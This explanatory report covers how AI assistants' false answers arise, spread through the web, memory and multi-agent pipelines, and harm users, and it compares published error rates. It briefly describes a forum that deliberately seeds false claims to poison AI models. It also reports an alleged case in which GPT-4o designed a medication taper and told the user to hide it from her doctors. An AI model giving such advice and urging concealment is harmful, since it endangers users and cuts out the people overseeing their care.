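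False answers spread especially easily through research papers, because authors often copy references from each other's bibliographies without opening the works. Google Scholar, a search engine for research, also lists some works based only on other papers' references. So once a paper cites an invented article, even a careful author who searches for the title might find an entry and conclude that the article exists.

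### The web: false pages as sources

Within two months in 2026, a website called News-USA Today quoted five supposed experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, none of whom exists. After the EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another article quoting an invented executive director. The EFF's account, which Techdirt republished in June, attributes the quotes to either AI or deliberate fabrication. It doesn't establish which, because nobody at the site replied.

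The same kind of mistake produced several invented experts with different names, which are harder to clean up than one recurring name. A search for "Sarah Chen" will miss "Javier Morales". An assistant that searches the web for the EFF's opinion could retrieve any of these articles and present the quote as real. The EFF's account documents the false pages but doesn't report an assistant repeating them.

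A false web page can lead to a false answer from an assistant. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The answer came from its Search Assist feature, which writes short answers from web pages and links to one or two of them, as DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages. This answer linked to a false article on a site called WKNA49 and to an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

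The story started on Reddit. Members of the r/poisonai forum post misinformation in the hope that AI models will absorb it, and the claim that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies had become a favorite, as Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. WKNA49 then published a version as if it were news. DuckDuckGo's users got the story through that article, which the answer linked to instead of Reddit.

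The published screenshot shows a search for "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes that he died. Reliable outlets rarely write about events that didn't happen, so a search like this mostly returns false reports. A user who asked for news about the president might have received a correct answer from the same system.

A standard grounding check would have passed the answer, because the WKNA49 article supported it. A stricter rule that required support from both linked pages would have caught the error, because the ABC report had nothing to do with Trump. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that people had tricked Search Assist.

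False web pages can mislead an assistant even when their writers don't mean to deceive anyone. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which puts AI-written answers above search results, presented as fact an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees that power computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, describes the case.

Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop assistants from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after it had published articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. An assistant might repeat a corrected claim because it answers from its weights without searching, because its search doesn't return the fact check, or because it gives more weight to a larger number of false pages.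 A company that finds a false claim about itself in an assistant's answers therefore can't count on a correction on its own website to remove it.

### Memory and agents: one system's output as another's input

An assistant with memory can carry an error from one session into later ones. Suppose the shop's assistant tells the man with the headphones that he has 30 days to return them, and saves a note that his return period ends on June 30. That note goes into each of his later sessions. If the shop corrects its policy page the next day, the model receives two conflicting statements, and it might well use the one that seems to be about this customer.

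Without memory, each new session would have an independent 35% chance of the wrong answer, but a wrong answer saved to memory can determine every later answer this customer gets. Unlike a semantic cache, memory repeats the error to only one person, so an operator who looks for the same false statement across thousands of accounts won't find it. If the note doesn't record where the date came from, the model can't tell whether the customer supplied it, the order system returned it, or the model itself made it up in an earlier answer.

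When several agents share a job, one agent's error can take a different form in another's output. Suppose the shop has one agent look up the return period, a second list the customers who can still return their headphones, and a third email them. If the first agent reports 30 days instead of 14, the second can list the wrong customers without making a mistake itself. The emails might say only "You can still return your headphones," so searching them for a wrong number of days would find nothing. The shop would have to check the order dates to find the error.

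Agents that run on the same model don't check for mistakes independently, so adding more of them helps less than it would if they did. If five later agents each had an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, all five would miss it with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. But if the mistake is a self-consistent error, an agent that checks it by answering the question again will reach the same wrong answer. The error then gets past all five almost every time, and the final result looks better checked than it is.

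The react-codeshift case involved a chain like this, spread over months and many owners. One model wrote the skill, people copied the file, and agents that may have run on different models apparently acted on it without having to invent the name themselves.

### Do people absorb the models' errors?

A lawyer who files a ruling invented by a model has clearly repeated the model's error. It is much harder to tell whether people's own judgments shift toward the mistakes of the models they consult. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for such a shift on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

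The study first measured how similar the models' errors were. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now outdated, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. When a model gives an event a 70% chance, its error is −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers had probably been in the training text hardly changed the correlations.

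Correlated errors reduce the benefit of asking several models. If *k* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, their average is about as good as that of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, close to Spiro's figure of 1.3, so averaging all three forecasts is little better than using one.

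The high correlation doesn't prove that the models share false beliefs, though, because each model's error depends on the same outcome. If two forecasters each tossed a coin to choose between 30% and 70%, on questions where half the events happen, their forecasts would be unrelated, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. Both forecasts would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

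To test whether such biases had reached people, Spiro compared community forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro used the last forecast before November 2022 and the first one after February 1, 2023. The community's forecasts had moved slightly toward the models', with a correlation of 0.20.

That movement could have an innocent explanation. As news comes in, people's forecasts move toward the truth, and the models' forecasts are also closer to the truth than a guess would be. Spiro therefore fitted an equation that separates the two influences:

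shift = *a* + *b* × (outcome − old forecast) + *c* × (model's forecast − old forecast)

Here *b* measures movement toward the truth, and *c* measures any additional movement toward the models. The estimate for *c* was 0.023. When the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the community's, the community's forecast rose by about 0.2 points, all else equal. The effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36), so the study found no evidence that the models' biases had spread to these forecasters.

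The test doesn't rule out that the models influenced Metaculus forecasters either. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need around 500 questions. The forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, because their mean squared error was 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject have much more reason to defer to it.

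The timing weakens the test further. The later community forecasts could date from only two months after ChatGPT appeared, before anyone on Metaculus could have consulted GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro's comparison therefore works only if the first version of ChatGPT had much the same biases as these later models.

A final test compared which topics people and models misjudged most. Across five topics, the correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterward. If people had been copying the models, the correlation should have risen. But the change was not statistically significant, and five topics are too few to show much.

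If the earlier resemblance is real, chatbots can't have caused it, because people didn't have them yet. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, some of the errors that spread most easily may be ones that many users already believe, because users have no reason to check an answer they agree with.

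## How often do deployed assistants give false answers?

In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers published error rates ranging from under 5% to 90%. They asked assistants different questions, used different judges and counted different things as errors. These choices can change the measured error rate more than switching to another assistant would.

### ChatGPT

The closest thing to a measurement of everyday use dates from August 2025. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave four models prompts that were representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grader (a language model that checks another model's claims, here with web access) then looked for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI published these results for the four models, all of which are now outdated:

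| Model | Share of claims that were false | Share of answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The claim-level rate includes minor errors, whereas the response-level rate covers only answers with a major error. An average answer from gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims, of which about 0.34 were false. If false claims were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one, but only 4.8% contained a major error. If all the false claims had been in that 4.8%, each of those answers would have contained about seven on average, which is nearly every claim in it, so many of the false claims were probably minor errors in other answers.

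OpenAI also had people judge claims that the grader had picked out, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. But if the people saw a typical mix of claims, they and the grader disagreed on about 250 in every 1,000, far more than the 45 in 1,000 of gpt-5-thinking's claims that the grader marked as false. The true rates could therefore be well above or below the published ones, although an operator that knows how often its grader errs can correct for this. The ranking of the four models is more reliable because the same grader judged them all.

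The choice of questions makes an even bigger difference. Without web search, gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, which is about nine times the share of false claims in its responses to typical prompts.

By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting results on deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses three sets:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts
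- conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, where mistakes matter most

A grader with web access again looked for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

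OpenAI states that these results "do not reflect production prevalence", because it chose prompts on which models were most likely to hallucinate. A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 8% or from 2% to 0.8%. Reducing the 2025 rates by 60% doesn't make sense either, because those rates came from different models and easier prompts.

A test built from conversations that users flagged can also show an improvement where there was none. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells 35% of customers that they have 30 days to return their headphones, and some of them flag the answer. Everyone who flagged it got the false answer, but if the company sends their question to the same model again, only 35% of the new answers will be false. This effect can't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because the model improved by about as much on the other two sets. Users also flag only the errors they notice,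 so flagged conversations are less likely to include popular misconceptions.

OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family, and its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the advances. Two OpenAI reports from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, again cover cases that users flagged.

### Google's AI Overviews

The AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times, whose article The Star ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 SimpleQA questions as Google searches in October 2025, when a Gemini 2 model answered the most complex ones, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. It used its own AI systems to check the answers. The questions were not a random sample of what people ask Google, which outsiders can't obtain.

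The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. With this many questions, chance would typically move a score of 91% by less than one percentage point, so the improvement on these questions is almost certainly real.

Grounding got worse over the same period. In October, 37% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, and by February this had risen to 56%. So although the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, the share that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% (85% × 63%) to about 40% (91% × 44%).

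A false answer can also link to a source that contains the correct one. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organization's own website, which lists him. Asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, it answered 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three links was a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

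Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, for example, a perfect system would score only 97%, and up to a third of the apparent errors in February could be mistakes in the test. Google's more serious objection was that the questions don't resemble what people search for, since OpenAI's results show that SimpleQA is much harder than typical prompts. In Google's own test, 28% of Gemini 3's answers were incorrect, but the company said that AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results.

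According to Oumi's analysis, Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search shows an AI Overview and that real searches are as hard as SimpleQA. Neither is likely, since many people use Google just to find a particular website. A better formula is:

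wrong answers per hour = 571 million × share of searches with an overview × share of overviews that are wrong

If 40% of searches showed an overview and 2% of those were wrong, there would be about 4.6 million wrong answers an hour. At the same 40%, about 4.4% of overviews would have to be wrong to reach even 10 million. "Tens of millions" is therefore possible but unproven. If only 20% of searches showed an overview and only 1% of those were wrong, there would still be more than a million wrong answers an hour.

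Google may write a new answer each time someone searches, so the same query can produce a correct answer and then a wrong one seconds later. A test that runs each question once can't distinguish an error that one searcher in ten gets from one that everyone gets.

### Questions about voting

Voting rules differ between American states and often change between elections, so a model's training text quickly goes out of date. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, tested six models in June 2026. It asked each model 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, with web search turned on. Researchers wrote full answers from official sources beforehand. A language model then flagged possible faults in the models' answers, and seven analysts made the final judgments.

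de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, report that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave November 4 as the date of the election, which was on November 3. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and the share that were outdated or inaccurate rose from 12% to 18%.

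In English, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and between 61% and 66% for the other four models. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so small differences between models mean little. They chose states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.

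A second study found a similar overall rate. The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search features for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and the American broadcaster NPR reported the results just before the November 2026 elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's report, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate. The study found that 5.9% of answers could mislead voters, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

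The two studies therefore report similar shares of outdated or inaccurate answers (12% and 13.9%), but they differ on how many could mislead a voter. ISD counts all of its 12% as potentially misleading, while IFPG counts fewer than half of its faulty answers. ISD's figure might be too low, because its coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that omits a required step and so could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, all 29% of answers that fell short could cause problems for a voter.

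Error rates in the IFPG study varied widely around the average. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude's mistakes included registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

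Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, a connection meant for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This objection is reasonable because, as the earlier headphones example shows, system instructions and search can change an answer completely. IFPG said it had also checked Claude's answers on the web and found them comparable to those from the API. ISD also used an API for every model except Muse Spark, and de la Fuente and colleagues likewise warn that voters might see different answers in the apps.

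Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions. OpenAI said an experiment designed to elicit a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That criticism applies much more to NPR's own test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, than to plain questions about deadlines.

The highest rate comes from the broadest definition of failure. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and experts judged over 12,500 responses, according to anchorchange, a newsletter whose author is one of those experts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes the study as finding that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, so more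 than half of the answers failed only because of bias or poor sources, which are faults other than hallucination. The 36% is about three times ISD's share of outdated or inaccurate answers, but Forum AI asked about a wider range of political topics than ISD did and counted any answer with a single wrong detail.

Missing links can raise a failure rate in the same way. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from fall 2025 and winter 2026, and fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. A study that required such a link would have counted most of these answers as failures, even if every statement in them was true.

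### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, comes closer to measuring what many users experience. It tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four versions that differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model attempted every task six times, without web search or other tools.

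The researchers used these six attempts to calculate how likely a model is to be right four times out of four. If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance that four picked at random are all right is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model that gets five of the six right is right 83% of the time on a single try, but has only a one-in-three chance (5/15) of being right all four times. Multiplying these chances for the four versions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right.

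The best five models got 96% to 98% of tasks right on a single try. Their probability of getting all 16 tries right, four at each of four versions of a task, averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. So if 16 users asked one of these models the same simple question in four different versions, four users to each, at least one would get a wrong answer about 14% of the time.

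GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would be right on all 16 tries at a task only about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but the actual figure is 92.4%. Its errors are concentrated in a few tasks, which explains the gap. It is wrong on 2.2% of single tries, and the chance that four tries at a randomly chosen task are all wrong is 2.1%, so nearly all of its mistakes come from tasks that it gets wrong almost every time.

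The weakest model in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was much more erratic: it was wrong on 31.3% of single tries, but on all four tries only 16.4% of the time. This contrast fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. The match isn't exact, because Humanity's First Exam records only whether an answer is right, and a model that fails every try at a task might give a different wrong answer each time.

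Models from several companies failed some of the same tasks. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. On the other three versions combined, the models failed only 11 of 324 attempts. A user who got a wrong answer would probably have had more success changing the puzzle slightly than trying another company's assistant.

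Like OpenAI's prompts in 2026, these tasks are not typical. The researchers kept a task only if at least one model in a panel of older ones had failed it, so the error rates are higher than on randomly chosen easy tasks. Most tasks include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading one, for example by miscounting objects. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often models get dates or rules wrong. One kind of mistake also occurs with factual questions. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one or accepted a false premise, as DuckDuckGo did with the search about Trump's death.

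The grading, at least, is more dependable than in OpenAI's test of ChatGPT conversations, because the grader compared each response with a reference answer instead of looking up the truth. A second model audited the grading and found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be right. People got about 91% of the final tasks right, less than the best models scored on a single try. But each person tried a task only once, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

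### What do these rates imply for everyday use?

The measurements differ so much in method that their rates can't be averaged or ranked.

| Measurement | Questions | Judge | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts | Model with web access | A major false claim | 4.8% to 22% of answers |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Deliberately difficult prompts | Model with web access | Any factual error | About 60% below the previous model (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
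| Oumi | SimpleQA | Oumi's AI systems | A wrong answer | 9% of AI Overviews |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states | Analysts with help from a model | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% of English answers |
| IFPG | Voting logistics | Dewey Square Group | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% of answers |
| Forum AI | Elections | Experts | A factual error | Nearly 36% of answers |
| Kelly and colleagues | Easy tasks that older models failed | Model with reference answers | A wrong answer on one try | 2% to 4% for the best five models |

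In 2026, assistants were still often wrong on difficult or fast-changing factual questions, even with web search. Oumi and the two voting studies found that roughly one answer in ten was wrong, although they used different questions and different assistants. Some assistants did much worse than others on the same questions. Newer models made fewer errors than older ones in OpenAI's and Oumi's repeated tests, which is good evidence of progress.

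None of this gives a current error rate for all the answers that ChatGPT or Google produces. That rate depends on what people ask. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 10% of hard factual questions and 1% of everything else. If hard questions make up 5% of its use, its overall error rate is 1.45%, and if they make up 30%, it is 3.7%. People also ask assistants to rewrite emails or suggest names for a cat, and the answers may contain no factual claims. Counting those conversations lowers the overall rate, but it doesn't make the assistant more reliable for someone who asks about a voting deadline.

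Only an assistant's operator can draw a random sample of its users' conversations. OpenAI's 2025 test came close to using such a sample, but OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's models several times since. The rate of false answers on typical prompts is probably lower now, though the published results don't show by how much.

Even a perfect random sample could fail to show how far a falsehood had spread. In a sample of 1,000 from a million answers, a falsehood that had reached 1,000 people would appear once on average, and a single appearance would look the same as a mistake that only one person had seen.

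## What harm do false answers do to users?

A false answer harms a user only if the user believes it, acts on it and can't undo the result in time. The man who hears that he has 30 days to return his headphones loses nothing if his receipt shows the correct 14 days, if he decides to keep them, or if he learns the real rule on day 10. A simple multiplication captures these steps:

expected harm = *N* × *b* × *a* × *u* × *L*

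Here *N* is the number of people who get the false answer, *b* is the share of them who believe it, *a* is the share of believers who act on it, and *u* is the share of those who can't undo the result in time. *L* is the average loss. Suppose 1,000 customers hear "30 days" and 70% believe it. Of these, 20% try to return their headphones after day 14, and the shop turns half of them away, at a loss of $80 each. Then 70 customers (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5) lose $5,600 in total, or $5.60 per false answer.

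Halving any one input halves the harm. A warning that cut belief from 70% to 35% would reduce harm as much as the shop turning away a quarter of late returns instead of half. Timing affects *u* most. If the shop emails everyone a correction on day 10, *u* falls almost to zero, but sending it on day 15 helps nobody.

Even if few users act on a false answer, they can account for most of the total harm when the loss is large. Suppose 1,000 people read that a dangerous symptom is harmless, and 70% believe it. If 1% of the believers skip the doctor, and half of those find out too late, three or four people might lose their health or their lives.

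### Do people check answers?

In recorded conversations, most users continue without visibly checking the answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Of these replies, 368,644 followed a checkable claim or recommendation, and 28.7% of those asked for evidence or disputed the answer. This percentage doesn't measure how many errors people catch, because many of the answers were presumably right and the transcripts don't show whether users looked elsewhere. The data also exclude people who read an answer and never replied.

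The answers were often inconvenient to check. About 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The saved records may lack some links that users saw.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked what 199 people did outside the chat, using a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited. The participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared beside a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot might name Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins as the first non-primates to recognize themselves in a mirror.

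Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Checking depended mostly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots more checked other sources less. Whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on whether they checked. People probably check less in normal use, since these participants knew that the extension was recording them.

Participants who generally used more AI sources gave more accurate answers, whereas visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest a second AI tool as a possible check. However, participants were not more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than usual, so the habit may just be more common among people who are good at this kind of task.

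### Explanations and citations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight two-choice questions. For each question they saw an AI's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers asked participants not to search the web. The AI's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

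| What the AI answer included | Participants who agreed when it was wrong | Participants who agreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, people agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. So the 78.2% figure is probably too high for ordinary questions, but it may be reasonably accurate for questions about popular misconceptions.

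Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI when it was right, but did not protect them when it was wrong. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.

The sources in that experiment were real pages that tended to be accurate. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also tested invented and broken references. They showed text from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people representative of American adults, on nine topics such as how often adults need vaccines. References increased people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it, and invalid references had as much effect as valid ones. A citation can therefore make a false answer more convincing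 to people who don't open it. Opening it doesn't help if the page contains the same falsehood, as in DuckDuckGo's answer about Trump.

### Tone and warnings

Confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers, and hedged wording lowers it, according to earlier research summarized in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Hedging can help users considerably if it marks the answers that are wrong. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers used their knowledge of the correct answers to hedge all 36 wrong answers and none of the right ones. Users' acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right answers fell from 79% to 74%, a change that was not statistically significant.

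A deployed assistant doesn't have the correct answers to guide where it hedges. When the researchers placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedged answers were right, and people wrongly lowered their opinion of those too. This method also can't be expected to catch a self-consistent error that the model has high confidence in.

Li and Aral used color highlighting to show how confident the model was in each part of a text. The highlighting reduced trust even when it marked some passages as highly certain. Perhaps any marking of confidence reminds people that the text could be wrong.

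In the study by Yazan and colleagues, a friendly tone roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer. The friendly chatbot, which half of them used, added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The researchers emphasize that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance. Friendliness probably makes people more likely to agree with answers in general, which does harm when the answer is false.

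General warnings do little to protect users from false answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer and two other interventions each reduced reliance on wrong answers in some conditions. But they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

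Specific warnings look more promising than a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes, which applies equally to every sentence. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study, covering three kinds of task, in which people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. For example, a customer who is warned that the assistant often gets return periods wrong knows what to check.

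### Health

Many people who look up a medical question see an AI answer without asking for one. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 searches across seven countries, 51% of health queries returned an AI-written result, compared with 5% of shopping queries.

In January 2026, Google removed some of its AI health summaries after a Guardian investigation found false and misleading information in them (Gregory, 2026). Experts called one summary, about liver function tests, "dangerous" and "alarming". Google described its AI Overviews as "helpful" and "reliable". Someone who wrongly concludes that a test result is normal may put off seeing a doctor, and removing the summary later doesn't inform people who have already read it. The Guardian's findings establish a risk of harm, but not how many people were harmed.

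In another Guardian article, Gregory accused Google of playing down warnings that its medical advice may be wrong. Google says it tells people in AI Overviews when it's important to seek expert advice. More prominent warnings would be easy to add, but the trial with medical students suggests they might have little effect.

Besides making false statements, a chatbot can fail to help users even when its model performs well on its own. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized study in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, either with a chatbot or with whatever resources they normally used. The three models, now outdated, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The right information evidently got lost in the conversations, so testing the models alone would have greatly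 overstated their value to patients.

In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California after her death. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication and was effectively practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. It also alleges that GPT-4o told her to hide the 25-day plan from her doctors, IBTimes UK reported. Her daily dose of lamotrigine went from 400 milligrams to zero, according to the complaint. No court has tested the allegation that this contributed to her death, EconoTimes noted.

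The alleged fault is mainly bad advice. A plan to stop taking a drug is neither true nor false, although it may be based on a false belief that stopping is safe. A detector that checks factual claims one at a time might therefore find nothing to flag in the plan itself.

### Money and travel

The evidence about financial harm comes mostly from experiments in which participants lost no money. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people chose between cars using either ordinary search or a tool based on a language model, which occasionally gave wrong product information. Users of the AI tool were more satisfied even when their decisions were less accurate. Yazan and colleagues note that these users also tended to accept the first answer they got. Someone who makes the same mistake when buying a car may not notice until it uses more fuel than expected, and selling it then would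 mean another loss.

Yazan and colleagues also cite a study of AI financial advisers in which people trusted an extroverted one more, although its guidance was worse. High satisfaction scores are therefore weak evidence that an assistant gives good advice about money.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and then looked for it in participants' finished work. The 77 participants took a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip, with a search engine open beside the chatbot. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, people who relied on the chatbot most often copied whole paragraphs, and some kept false information even though they had hesitated over it. People under time pressure may therefore act on a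 claim that they only half believe.

No real trip went wrong in that experiment, but Air Canada's chatbot did give a passenger misleading information, while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Travel errors are often hard to undo because they have to be corrected before departure. For example, someone who learns at the airport that they needed a visa has no time to get one.

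### When many people get the same false answer

The formula gives the same result whether 1,000 people receive the same false answer or each receives a different one. In practice, a recurring error can do more damage, or at least go unnoticed for longer. Little research measures this directly, so the numbers in these examples are invented.

Small losses can add up without anyone noticing the total. Suppose an assistant gives 12,000 people the wrong deadline for canceling a subscription, and each pays $10 for an extra month. Together they lose $120,000. A single customer who lost that much would probably hire a lawyer, but few people will spend an hour disputing $10. If one in 500 complains, the company gets 24 complaints, perhaps over several weeks and handled by several employees, who may assume that each customer misread the terms.

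A shared deadline makes mistakes harder to undo. Suppose an airline can rebook 50 people a day. If false answers mislead ten passengers a day for 50 days, all 500 get new flights, but if one false answer misleads all 500 on the day before a holiday, 450 are stuck. The number of misled passengers is the same, but *u* rises from 0% to 90% because everyone needs help at once. A wrong voting date, like the one Muse Spark gave in the voting study, is worse because no one can vote after the polls close. If enough people in one district miss the same election, the error could also affect people who never used the assistant.

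People harmed by an assistant's false answer usually don't know about each other. The assistant answers in private sessions, so a customer who loses money may blame a misunderstanding and never learn that thousands of others got the same answer. By contrast, any reader can spot a mistake in a newspaper, and a printed correction may reach the same audience.

The usual ways of checking answers can make this worse. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues most often said they settled on an answer when several sources agreed. In a smaller study of 16 people, also in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some participants became more confident when ChatGPT gave the same answer several times. That confidence is misplaced when the error is self-consistent, and so is confidence gained from a friend who asked the same assistant.

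Contradictions, by contrast, make people more wary. In the experiment with 308 people, participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with only 69.7% when it contradicted itself. A recurring error may come without any contradiction, and users now see fewer competing accounts that might expose it. According to a post on a BMJ blog, AI summaries cut visits to websites by 40% to 60% and replace a range of sources with one answer that seems definitive.

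### What would people have used instead?

A false answer makes someone worse off only if they would otherwise have found a better one. Without the assistant, they might have searched the web, asked a doctor or guessed.

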